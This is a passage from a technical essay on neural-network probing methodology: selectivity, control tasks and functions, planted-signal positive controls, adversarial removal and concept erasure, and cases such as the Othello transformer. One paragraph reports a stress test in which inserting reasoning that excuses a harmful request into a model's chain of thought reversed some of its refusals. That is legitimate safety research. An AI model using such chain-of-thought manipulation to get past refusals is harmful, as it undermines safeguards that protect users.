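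"Must" is too strong, because a probe that can memorise random labels for 88% of words could still rely heavily on word identity. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a plain-language account of the same work, is more careful about the comparison of ELMo's two layers, saying that the result "merely reopens the question". The reversal also doesn't occur in every case, since for dependencies with a bilinear probe, the first layer had slightly higher selectivity too (6.7 against 6.2).

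### Zero selectivity with complete information

Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 equally common words, and half of them have a property that doesn't depend on context. Every word appears in both the training set and the test set, and a coin toss determines each word's control label. The table shows roughly how a linear probe would do on four representations.

| Representation | Mutual information, bits | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
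|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, on for words with the property | 1 | 100% | 52% | 48 |
| 1,000 units, one for each word | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Two units, with the property present when exactly one is on | 1 | 50% | 52% | −2 |
| One unit, on or off at random | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

(Control accuracy is 52% in two rows because 1,000 coin tosses rarely split evenly between groups of words, and the probe can exploit the difference.)

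In the second row, the probe learns each word's label separately. Its selectivity of zero rightly suggests that the network hasn't grouped the words by the property, and that the probe would fail on a word it wasn't trained on. But the representation still determines the property completely, so zero selectivity doesn't mean the information is missing. In the third row, the information is also complete, but the linear probe can't extract it, and its selectivity is about the same as for the random unit in the last row.

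Selectivity can be negative for a representation that clearly contains the information. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, an MLP probe on the untrained network found the right dependency 86.5% of the time, but its selectivity was −9.0 because the control task of pointing to the first or last word is easier than parsing a sentence.

The probe in the running example, with an accuracy of 51.0%, would have a selectivity near or below zero regardless of why it failed. A weaker probe might raise the selectivity by lowering control accuracy, but it would also exclude functions that might have read the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case where such functions mattered: a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

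### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues argue against restricting the probe, since the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate of the mutual information between the representation and the property. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the property, because a probe can learn only from information the representation contains.

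They also object to the design of control tasks, which give each word a fixed label. This removes the ambiguity of real text, where "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, so a probe can score higher on selectivity by being bad at memorising, even though memorising words is a large part of learning a language.

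Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP probe often mislabelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, and did so more than their linear probe. They thought the MLP might be combining separate signs of plurality and of being a name into a distinction that ELMo doesn't make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe makes fewer errors overall, so relying on the more selective one would mislead researchers more often.

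For an absence claim, Pimentel and colleagues' case for using the strongest probe is more convincing, but the strongest probe is the one that predicts best on new data, which isn't always the most flexible. When Hai and Li searched language models for demographic attributes, linear probes made 69 of 72 possible detections, compared with 53 for a small neural network and 46 for a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel. With so little data, noise hurt the nonlinear probes more than their extra flexibility helped.

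In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose *control functions*, which change the representation and leave the labels alone. A control function c strips information from the vector, for example by replacing it with the word's fastText vector. The gain is what the original vector adds:

gain = I(Z; R) − I(Z; c(R)) = H(Z | c(R)) − H(Z | R).

For English parts of speech, the probe on BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the probe on fastText left 0.39, an estimated gain of 0.16 bits. For the type of grammatical relation between two words, the gain was 0.55 bits. The true gain is never negative, but the estimate can be, as it was for parts of speech in Turkish, because

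estimated gain = true gain + error of the probe on c(R) − error of the probe on R.

An estimated gain of zero is no better evidence that the information is absent than a selectivity of zero is, because a poor probe on the original vectors can produce either.

### How close the two controls are

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by splitting the log loss into one term for the information in the representation and another for the probe's error. They also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe.

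Their argument measures selectivity in log loss instead of accuracy. With C for the control label, subtracting the log loss on the real task from the log loss on the control task gives

H(C) − H(Z) + I(Z; R) − I(C; R) + error on the control task − error on the real task.

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the representation, so I(C; R) is zero. This leaves the mutual information of interest, a constant, and a difference between two errors. The gain has the same form.

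The assumption doesn't fit the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang. There the word determines the label, so if the vector determines the word, I(C; R) is as large as it can be, namely H(C). The expression then becomes

−H(Z | R) + error on the control task − error on the real task.

With perfect probes both errors are zero, and selectivity in log loss is zero or negative no matter how much information the representation contains. It is positive only when the probe does worse on the random labels than on the real ones. Selectivity should therefore shrink as researchers follow the advice to use stronger probes, and this shrinkage isn't evidence of missing information. The problem is smaller when ranking probes on a single representation, because I(C; R) is the same for all of them.

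Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria in over 10,000 probe settings on multilingual BERT, and report that the criteria "highly agree". The rank correlations between selectivity and gain were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings. They consider these correlations high because switching between accuracy and log loss within one criterion gave similar values, from 0.06 to 0.18, but those are also low. Part of the disagreement is probably because selectivity used accuracy and gain used log loss, which is a reason to report both.

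### Baselines that settle neither presence nor absence

A further objection to all these controls is that a probe could recover a word's neighbours from its vector and use them to work out the word's grammatical role, even if BERT represented no grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained a small probe to identify a word's neighbours from its BERT vector alone. It identified the next word 62% of the time at the third layer and the previous word 51% of the time at the second. At the embedding layer, which contains no information about context, its accuracy was at most about 12%.

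Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and ask whether any common baseline can reject it. They consider random word vectors, control tasks, embeddings without context, and networks with random weights. Control tasks can't reject it because neighbouring words don't help predict random labels. Networks with random weights do mix in context, but nobody knows how else they differ from the trained network. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that none of the baselines can determine whether linguistic structure is present.

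A vector can contain information about a linguistic property without encoding linguistic structure. If the neighbouring words can be recovered from the vector, and the grammatical role can be determined from those words, then the vector contains information about that role, and the claim that it contains zero bits is false. The objection applies more directly to claims that a network represents grammar itself.

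Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiments with restricted probes matter more for claims of absence. They predicted grammatical relations from BERT's embedding layer and from its sixth layer, the best layer for this task. The embedding layer did better with up to 1,024 training examples, and the sixth layer overtook it only with more. Kunz and Kuhlmann think simple rules, such as that "the" is a determiner, are easier to learn from the embeddings. A researcher who tried to increase selectivity by shrinking the training set could therefore shrink it so far that six layers of processing appeared to have added nothing.

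Even the length of the vector mattered. ELMo's embeddings are shorter than its later vectors, and repeating every number doubles their length without adding information. Yet the doubled embeddings beat ELMo's first layer with up to about 2,000 training examples. With all the training data, they reached 73%, while the first layer reached 86%.

### Labels fixed for a type or for an example

Some recent work uses "control task" for a different procedure. Barez and colleagues describe it as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring a word to always get the same label. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way task in 13 language models, and the probe's average accuracy fell to 33.2%.

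If each example gets a random label, memorising the training labels doesn't help a probe on new examples, so any probe averages about 33% accuracy, however flexible it is. This control is the same as the shuffled-label baseline. It can reveal a leak between training and test data, but selectivity measured against it is only accuracy above chance.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) draws a conclusion about absence from such a control. It gave each multiple-choice question a random answer letter and probed five versions of a vision-language model at two positions. At one position, selectivity was below 10 points in every version, which the paper calls consistent with "no answer-specific structure". But if each question appears only once, control accuracy is about 25%, so accuracy on the real answers could have been almost 35%. At the other position, selectivity exceeded 25 points in all five versions.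 For three of them, however, the probe's log loss was worse than that of guessing from the letters' frequencies, and the estimated lower bound on mutual information was zero. This estimate can therefore be zero even when the probe is much more accurate on the real answers than on the control.

Control tasks are similarly limited when the training and test sets share no words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count characters, argues that control tasks don't apply to such data because memorising words doesn't help at test time. This is a good reason to trust a probe's success, but it also means there is no control accuracy to show what the probe could have learned.

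*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the original idea to positions instead of words. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning lead to success on a task, but a probe could do well just by recognising how far into the reasoning a state occurs. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can learn only each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

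### Adding a surface-feature classifier

Random labels don't control for superficial features of the text that correlate with the real labels. *Excess Separability* addresses this problem in detecting contamination, the leakage of benchmark questions into a model's training data. A probe learns to tell suspect questions from reference questions that the model hasn't seen. If the two sets differ in topic or date, the probe can separate them even if the model has memorized none of the questions.

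The paper therefore uses a two-part control. The first part reruns the whole analysis with random labels, and a score above chance points to a leak in the pipeline. The second is the strongest classifier a researcher can build from surface differences between the sets. It combines averaged word embeddings, character sequences, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and the text's probabilities under an unrelated language model. "Excess separability" is the probe's balanced accuracy minus this classifier's.

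The surface classifier detects problems that random labels do not reveal. On WikiMIA, a test set whose two halves come from different dates, it separated the halves with 86% accuracy without using the model under test. A high probe score on WikiMIA is therefore no evidence of memorisation. On two parts of the Pile corpus, the classifier scored between 49% and 52%.

Subtracting the surface classifier's score from the probe's was unreliable. In simulations with no contamination, a test on the largest excess at any layer gave false positives 3% of the time when the surface classifier had 96 features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. The extra features made the classifier harder to train, so its accuracy fell and the probe looked better. The opposite error seems just as possible, since a small, well-chosen set of surface features could outscore a probe on thousands of activations and hide a real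 difference.

The paper's remedy compares layers using weights that add up to zero, so that the surface classifier's score cancels out. Any sign of contamination that is equally readable at every layer also cancels, so a null result can't exclude it. Surface differences may also be easier to read at some layers than at others. To correct for this, the paper splits the reference questions into two artificial groups and measures how well a probe separates them at each layer. On real models, this correction varied more than the test's null distribution did. Allowing for the correction's variance raised the one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

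### Control tasks in an absence claim

Researchers sometimes require a probe to reach a minimum selectivity before they count its accuracy as evidence that a representation contains the information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) sets such a minimum when testing whether probes can read a task, such as naming a country's capital, from a model's activations. Of 591 probes that fitted their training data almost perfectly, 426 ranked the right answer in their top ten for fewer than 10% of test examples. Requiring a minimum is a sensible guard against detecting information that isn't there. But a probe with high accuracy on both the real and the control task also falls short of the minimum, and that result is not evidence that the information is absent.

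For a claim of absence, a control task is more useful as a check that the probe can learn anything at all from these activations. Suppose that each prompt in the running example mentions one of 500 people, that all of them also appear in the training prompts, and that the researcher tosses a coin for each person to create control labels. With three probes, the results might be these:

| Probe | Accuracy on the property | Accuracy on the control task | Selectivity |
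|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 51.0% | 74% | −23 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 50.4% | 81% | −31 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 51.3% | 93% | −42 |

The control accuracies show that training worked and that the probes could identify most of the people from the activations. If these accuracies had been near 50%, the probes' failure to predict the property would mean much less, because the training might have gone wrong or the researcher might have picked a token from which little can be read. The negative selectivities do not measure how much information is present.

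Accuracy on the property doesn't rise with the size of the probe, so a slightly too simple decoder is a less likely explanation for the linear result. If accuracy had risen from 51% to 54% to 58%, that result would have been due to the decoder. Kunz and Kuhlmann likewise recommend plotting accuracy over successive restrictions instead of relying on one restricted probe. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes keeping every probe that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. For a claim of absence, the most complex of these probes matter most, and the researcher should also vary the amount of training data.

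An absence claim that covers all three probes has to pass the equivalence test for each one. If the prompts are independent, the largest MLP passes only with a margin of at least 3.1 points, so the claim fails at the three-point margin that the linear probe met.

High control accuracy doesn't show that a probe would have found the property, because reading the property may take a different kind of computation from recognising a person and recalling a label. For example, a representation could have one unit for each of the 500 people, plus two on/off units, with the property present only when exactly one of those two is on. A linear probe would score 100% on the control task and about 50% on the property, even though the representation contains the full bit of information about it.

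## Experiments in which the presence of the information is known

A control task shows that a probe can learn something from the activations, but not that it could have learned the property. To test whether it could have more directly, the researcher uses a positive control, running the same analysis on information that is known to be present and counting how often the analysis finds it.

This count determines how much a null result is worth. Suppose the analysis detects a known signal in a share s of runs, and gives a non-significant result 95% of the time when there is nothing to find. A non-significant result then favours absence over a signal of that strength by a factor of

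0.95 / (1 − s).

The ratio is about 2 to 1 if the analysis finds half of such signals, 5 to 1 if it finds 80%, and 95 to 1 if it finds 99%. A researcher who has never measured this fraction cannot know which ratio applies.

### Planting a signal

With a neural network, a researcher can create the known signal by editing stored activations:

1. Toss a coin to give each prompt an artificial yes/no label. If all prompts from a template share the real label, toss once per template. The unedited activations contain no information about these labels.
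2. Pick a random direction in the space of activations. Move the "yes" vectors a small distance along it and the "no" vectors the same distance the other way, in both the training and the test set.
3. Rerun the whole analysis with the artificial labels, including any choice of layer or weight decay.
4. Repeat with new tosses and directions, perhaps 100 times at each of several distances. Include a distance of zero, where about 5% of runs should be significant.
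5. Report the weakest signal that the analysis found in a stated share of runs, such as 80%.

The accuracy of the best linear probe is a better measure of the shift's strength than the distance alone. Suppose the shift separates the two class averages by a tenth of a standard deviation along the chosen direction. A probe that reads only that direction would be right 52% of the time. But activations are correlated, and if the other directions predict 99% of the variance along this one, a linear probe can use them to subtract most of the noise and reach 69%. For normally distributed activations, the best linear probe's accuracy is Φ(δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and δ is the separation in standard deviations of the noise that remains after the probe subtracts what the other directions predict.

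Planted signals also reveal a loss that power calculations on the test set miss, because a real probe has to learn the direction from limited data. In an idealised case with p uncorrelated activations of equal variance and n training prompts, a probe that assigns each vector to the nearer class average has an accuracy of about

Φ( δ² / ( 2 · √(δ² + 4p/n) ) ).

The table applies this formula to 4,096 activations, 8,000 training prompts and the 2,000 test prompts of the running example.

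| Accuracy of the best linear probe | Accuracy of the trained probe | Share of runs with a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50.9% | 18% |
| 58% | 52.2% | 61% |
| 60% | 53.4% | 91% |
| 65% | 57.2% | over 99% |

To be detected in 80% of runs, a signal must be strong enough for the best linear probe to read it with at least 59% accuracy. With only 2,000 training prompts, this minimum accuracy rises to about 63%. An estimate based only on the size of the test set would be just below 53%, which is correct for the trained probe but not for the information in the activations.

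### What a planted linear signal leaves untested

A probe that finds every planted shift may still miss a property that the network encodes in another form. A researcher can test for this by planting other forms. One way, which copies the earlier example of the two on/off units, is to shift each vector along one direction with a random sign, and along a second direction with the same sign for "yes" prompts and the opposite sign for "no" prompts. A linear probe will fail to detect this however large the shifts are, so its failure on the real property is not evidence against an encoding of this kind.

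Adding a shift to every prompt's representation also doesn't test whether the method can detect a property that is present in only a few prompts. The researcher adds the signal at the layer and token under study, so the test can't show whether the network stores the property somewhere else.

A more natural positive control puts the information in the prompt and lets the network encode it. For example, if the property is a user's nationality, some prompts can state it outright. This control tests the choice of token and layer as well as the probe. However, a network may encode an explicit statement much more strongly than something it has to infer, so the researcher should also try prompts that only hint at the nationality.

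### A score that could not show absence

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a positive control that failed. The study tested whether certain directions in a language model's activations, such as the one that separates refusing a request from complying, lie within a three-dimensional "moral subspace". This subspace is built from average differences in activations on datasets of moral content. The score is the fraction of a direction's length that lies inside the subspace, so it measures geometric overlap, not a probe's accuracy.

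Directions known to have moral content were each left out in turn and scored at the last token before OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's reply. They scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557 that only 5% of random directions exceeded. A low score for the refusal direction at that token therefore would not show that it had no moral content.

The activations at that token vary in few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the participation ratio,

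(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance along one of the principal directions. It equals the number of dimensions if all of them vary equally, and approaches 1 if one dominates. Here it was 14.7, compared with over 40 at tokens within the request. A random direction in about 15 dimensions typically has √(3/14.7), or 0.45, of its length in any three-dimensional subspace. In 4,096 equally varying dimensions the figure would be 0.03.

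Reblitz-Richardson describes the moral directions as scoring below random ones. This overstates the result, because 0.557 is the 95th percentile of the random scores. The typical random score is probably close to 0.45, so moral and random directions probably scored about the same. Either way, the score could not be used to distinguish moral directions from random ones.

A narrow position doesn't always cause this failure. In GPT-OSS-20B, the participation ratio at the corresponding token was also low, but the known moral directions scored 0.53, above the threshold of 0.48. The positive control is therefore more informative than the participation ratio alone.

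The threshold can also fail. In Qwen2.5-7B, one unit accounted for 59% of the activation variance, so nearly all random directions drawn to match that variance pointed the same way. This raised the threshold to 0.92, which hardly any real direction could have exceeded. Rescaling each unit to the same variance spread the activations over many more dimensions, though Reblitz-Richardson warns that rescaling may also flatten real structure.

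Another case, a behavioural one, shows why a test should be run at several strengths. Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that excused a harmful request into GPT-OSS-20B's chain of thought, and none of seven refusals changed, which seemed to show that reasoning could not reverse a refusal. In a later series with excuses ranging from weak to strong, the strongest reversed six of ten refusals, and five of the same ten in a replication.

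All this evidence comes from one research program and four models, and Reblitz-Richardson found each failure in only one or two of the models. The study also includes only failures that someone noticed, so it can't show how often such checks miss a faulty measurement.

### Neurons and brain scans from the same regions

Researchers need a second, more direct measurement to find out what a recording lost, because a signal planted in the recorded data can't show this. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI*, compared two measurements of the macaque face patches, brain regions that respond to faces. Electrodes recorded individual neurons, while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measured changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons.

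The monkeys saw photographs of five men from five angles. Neuroskeptic's *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?* reports that four monkeys had electrodes and five had scans, but only one had both.

Classifiers could decode the angle of the face from the fMRI data in every face patch, consistent with the recordings from neurons. They could not decode whose face it was, although neurons in the anterior patches carried that information very strongly. The mismatch between the scans and the neurons was most striking in a patch called AL, where the neurons encode both angle and identity. A researcher with only the scans might have concluded that AL contains no information about identity.

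Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure to the arrangement of the neurons. Neurons that prefer the same angle tend to lie close together, whereas those that prefer the same person are more scattered. For example, suppose a voxel averages 10,000 neurons, each of which responds more to one of two faces. If the neurons' preferences are random, they nearly cancel, and the voxel's preference is typically about 1% as strong as a single neuron's. If 60% of the neurons prefer the same face, the voxel's preference is 20% as strong.

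The angle of the face served as a positive control, and the classifier decoded it. The scanner therefore worked, the classifier had enough data to read at least one property, and the regions were the right ones. Yet the regions also held information about identity, which the classifier failed to decode. The colour control in Barnett and Fleming's experiment on zero has the same weakness, because decoding one property shows little about whether the analysis could detect another that the brain may encode differently.

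Dubois's (2013) thesis, *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI*, includes an earlier version of the comparison and explains what led to it. Dubois had used fMRI to look for signals of a familiar person's identity and found no significant evidence of them, even in regions where electrode recordings from human patients had revealed neurons tuned to particular people.

Researchers who study neural networks can read every activation directly, so they face this problem only when they average the vectors of all the tokens in a passage, or keep only a few principal components, before training a probe. Averaging can cancel opposite signals at different tokens, just as opposite signals can cancel within a voxel. Planting the signal before averaging, instead of after it, would reveal the loss.

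### An adversary at chance

Another way to create a known case is to start with activations that contain a property, try to remove it, and test whether a new probe can still predict it. Adversarial training was a popular removal method in 2018. A network learns its main task while a second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the unwanted property from the network's activations. Training also adjusts the network to lower the adversary's accuracy. When that accuracy falls to chance, the property appears to be gone.

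In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. The property they tested for was the race of the tweet's author, in two equally common categories. The race labels came from an earlier model that used location and wording, so they are closely tied to language. When the network was trained without an adversary, a classifier trained on its activations predicted race with 64.5% accuracy.

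After 50 rounds of adversarial training, the adversary predicted race correctly 49.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0% accuracy on about 10,000 tweets, 12 standard errors above chance. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new classifier reached 59.7%. When the network was trained on a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, a classifier could still predict race with 63.1% accuracy.

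The old and new classifiers belonged to the same decoder family, so the adversary's architecture didn't cause its failure. The adversary probably failed because the network kept changing in response to it, whereas the network was fixed when the new classifier was trained. Each time the adversary found a useful pattern, training altered the activations to remove it, and the adversary had to start again.

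Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the accuracy of recovering the property from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Larger adversaries did not improve the result for race and sentiment.

Elazar and Goldberg also repeated the experiment ten times and looked at tweets for which at least nine of the ten new classifiers predicted the race label correctly. These tweets contained rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words had received too few training updates for the adversary to remove their association with one group. The property may therefore be much easier to read from some tweets than an average accuracy of 56% suggests.

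### Probing representations after erasure

LEACE, described in the section on proofs, removes everything that a linear probe can use to lower its log loss, so it is a good way to test nonlinear probes. If a nonlinear probe can still predict the property better than chance after LEACE, the vectors still contain information about the property that linear probes can't detect, which explains a chance-level linear score on the same vectors.

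Separate linear probes for different groups can find information that a single linear probe misses, so a nonlinear probe isn't always necessary. Suppose one unit is +1 for women and −1 for men among nurses, and the reverse among surgeons, with equal numbers in all four groups. Women and men have the same average, so a single linear probe on this unit does no better than chance at predicting gender. A linear probe trained only on the nurses classifies every nurse correctly. A researcher who knows each person's profession, or can predict it from the same activations, could therefore use separate probes to recover gender. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) used separate linear probes for each class of the main task as a check. They often recovered more about a property from representations in which a single linear probe had found little.

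More recent methods try to remove nonlinear information too. According to *MANCE* (2026), IGBP repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the vectors towards the probe's decision boundary, where its prediction is least certain. Obliviator (2025) computes a large set of nonlinear features from the vectors and removes the combinations that best predict the property. MANCE itself allows only edits that keep the vectors close to ones the network naturally produces, to preserve other information.

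LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), tries to match the whole distribution of vectors across classes, not just their averages. It projects the vectors onto fewer dimensions, and the fewer it keeps, the harder the property is to recover. In some settings, nonlinear probes did little better than chance. But keeping only a few dimensions also discards other information, so success in those cases may be of little practical use.

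All these tests depend on which probes the researcher tries. The main test in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used a five-layer neural network, the strongest probe in a preliminary search. A further check applied three other probes to the same erased vectors: a four-layer network, a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples. The table shows how accurately these three recovered the erased property, in per cent. The two DIAL data sets use the collection of tweets from which Elazar and Goldberg took their race labels.

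| Data set | Majority class | Four-layer network | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, with gender erased | 53.7 | 55.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 |
| DIAL, mention task | 50.1 | 52.9 | 56.0 | 57.3 |
| DIAL, sentiment task | 63.1 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 62.4 |

On the mention task, the four-layer network scores 2.8 points above the baseline and nearest neighbours scores 7.2 points above it. If these are the true accuracies, the network's result implies that the vectors retain at least about 0.002 bits of information, and the nearest-neighbours result implies at least about 0.015 bits, more than six times as much. The simplest of the three probes found the most information, so a researcher can't rely on the deepest network to give the upper end of the range.

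The sentiment task is harder to judge because its classes are unbalanced, so log loss or AUROC would be a better test than accuracy.

Even complete removal may not bring a probe's score down to chance. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested methods for making an image classifier forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One method, SSD, cut the classifier's accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but a linear probe on its activations still recognised 70.2% of those images. After another method, SCRUB, the probe recognised 46.0%, close to the result for a network retrained without the class. General visual features are apparently enough to recognise nearly half of the images in a class. The retrained network is therefore the right baseline for a claim that the classifier has forgotten what it learned, although both networks contain information about the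 class.

### Properties a network keeps without needing them

A researcher may expect a property to be absent because the network has no use for it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training small recurrent networks, which read text one symbol at a time, to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at a random later position in half of the strings, independently of the answer, so detecting it could not help the network with the task.

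The network solved the task perfectly, and a probe could predict with 90.3% accuracy whether a string contained a c from the network's representation of it. Adversarial training didn't remove this information. When the adversary's accuracy was 47.8%, a newly trained classifier reached 95.3%, and the new classifier's accuracy stayed above 94% at every adversary strength tested.

They found a similar pattern with real sentences. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe of one of their recurrent networks still read tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% after training on ordinary sentences. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word embeddings. When the networks started with random embeddings, accuracy fell to about 63% in both versions, still well above the 50%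 expected from guessing.

These results affect how probable absence is before anyone trains a probe. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that the activations contain a signal at least as strong as the planted one, and the analysis detects 80% of such signals. A non-significant result favours absence by 4.75 to 1, but the initial odds were 9 to 1 against it, so the probability of absence rises only from 10% to about 35%. For that probability to reach 95%, the analysis would need to detect more than 99% of such signals.

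The appropriate initial probability depends on the network. Ravichander and colleagues found that representations with fewer units held less information about the irrelevant letter. Language models have far larger representations than these networks, which makes incidental information more likely, but they also have much more to represent. The experiments with strings are therefore a reason not to assume that information is absent, but they don't provide an initial probability for a modern model.

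Ravichander and colleagues add that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one for determining what a network relies on. If the negative result is sound, this fits the earlier point that a network can't use information it lacks.

### Choosing a design

Each design reveals some causes of a false null result and misses others.

| Design | Errors it can expose | Errors it cannot expose |
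|---|---|---|
| Planted linear signal | A weak or undertrained probe, or a fault in the analysis | Nonlinear encoding, or a loss before the signal was added |
| Known directions at the same position | A score or position that cannot separate presence from absence | A property encoded differently from the known ones |
| Neuron recordings alongside fMRI | Poor measurement | Information that the recorded neurons also lack |
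| New probe after adversarial training | An adversary that failed because the network kept changing | Information outside the new probe's decoder family |
| Several probe families after erasure | The wrong decoder family | Information that every family misses |
| Irrelevant property in a synthetic task | The assumption that a network drops what it doesn't need | Differences between small networks and large ones |

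For the running example, planted signals take the least work because they require only the stored activations. Suppose the linear probe detects a planted linear signal in 80% of runs when the signal is strong enough for the best linear probe to reach 59% accuracy. The probe's score of 51.0% is then moderate evidence against a linear signal at least that strong. If the probe detects the planted version of the two on/off units in only 5% of runs, which is how often it would report a signal when none was present, the same score is no evidence against information in that form.

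The network with 1,000 hidden units, which scored 51.3% on the property, may do better. If it finds the planted nonlinear signal in 95% of runs, its null result on the property favours absence over a signal of that form and strength by 19 to 1. The researcher can repeat this test for any other proposed encoding that can be written down and added to the activations.

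## Published failures to decode and what later work found

A planted signal tests for information in a form the researcher has thought of. Some analyses missed information in a form nobody had considered, and later researchers found it in the same network or recordings.

### Black and white discs in an Othello network

Othello is a board game for two players, black and white, on an 8 × 8 grid. A player who places a disc flips any opposing discs caught in a line between it and another of the player's own discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of the squares played, yet just 0.01% of its top predictions in new games were illegal.

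Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the activations represented the board. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained network. They concluded that any representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form". This claim covered only linear decoders, and when they tried probes with a hidden layer, the error fell to 1.7%.

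Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the lowest error at any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
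| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert the new labels, "mine" and "yours", into black and white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so working out its colour requires both the label and the turn, as in the example of the two on/off units. If a unit is high for "mine" and low for "yours", it is high for black discs on black's turns and for white discs on white's turns, so a linear probe for colour gets almost no information from it over a whole game. Separate linear probes for black's turns and white's turns would have worked, as in the earlier example of nurses and surgeons.

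About 47% of squares hold a disc, so always answering "empty" gives a 47% error. The original linear probes did far better than that overall, but they were probably not much better than chance at telling the colour of a disc. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time, which is close to what both teams found.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same success with "mine" and "yours". The accuracy of linear probes rose from 90.8% to 99.5% over the eight layers. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses the information in this form. They added the probe's directions to the activations to change a disc's owner, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without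 the edit.

Their baseline for an untrained network is harder to interpret because its error of 63% to 66% is worse than always answering "empty". The figure from Li and colleagues is therefore probably a better guide to what an untrained network provides.

Nanda and colleagues warn researchers against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network when they choose what to probe for. They also report a smaller failure, a drop in the accuracy of their linear probes towards the end of a game, which they could not explain. At that stage, the network often settles on legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the whole board. The network may skip computing the full board because it has a simpler way to find legal moves, or it may have learned the simpler way because it has difficulty computing the board.

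### Remembered items outside attention

In working memory experiments, participants often memorise two items and then see a cue that tells them which one the first test will cover. They still need to remember the other item because a second test may cover it. They can recall it later, so the brain must have stored it somehow, but the published claim was that ongoing brain activity carried no information about the uncued item.

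Lewis-Peacock and colleagues (2012) and Wolff and colleagues (2017), among others, found no lasting activity specific to such unattended items. *Premembering Experience* (2019), a review, states that these items "often have no detectable neural trace". One explanation is that the brain stores them in an "activity-silent" form, as temporary changes in the connections between neurons.

Wolff and colleagues recorded EEG from 19 people over two sessions each and could not decode the unattended item from the raw voltage during the delay. They could briefly decode it after they flashed an irrelevant picture on the screen, a method known as pinging. The flash did not make an item decodable when participants knew they could forget it. These results appeared to confirm that people held a silent trace of the item they still needed, and that the flash had revealed it.

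Schneegans and Bays (2017), in *Restoration of fMRI decodability does not imply latent working memory states*, questioned this kind of inference using a model that stores memories only in sustained activity. In a simulated memory task, an item's decodability declined and then recovered after a cue, as in earlier brain scans. A recovery in decoding is therefore compatible with a memory that was active all along, though the simulation doesn't show that the brain works this way.

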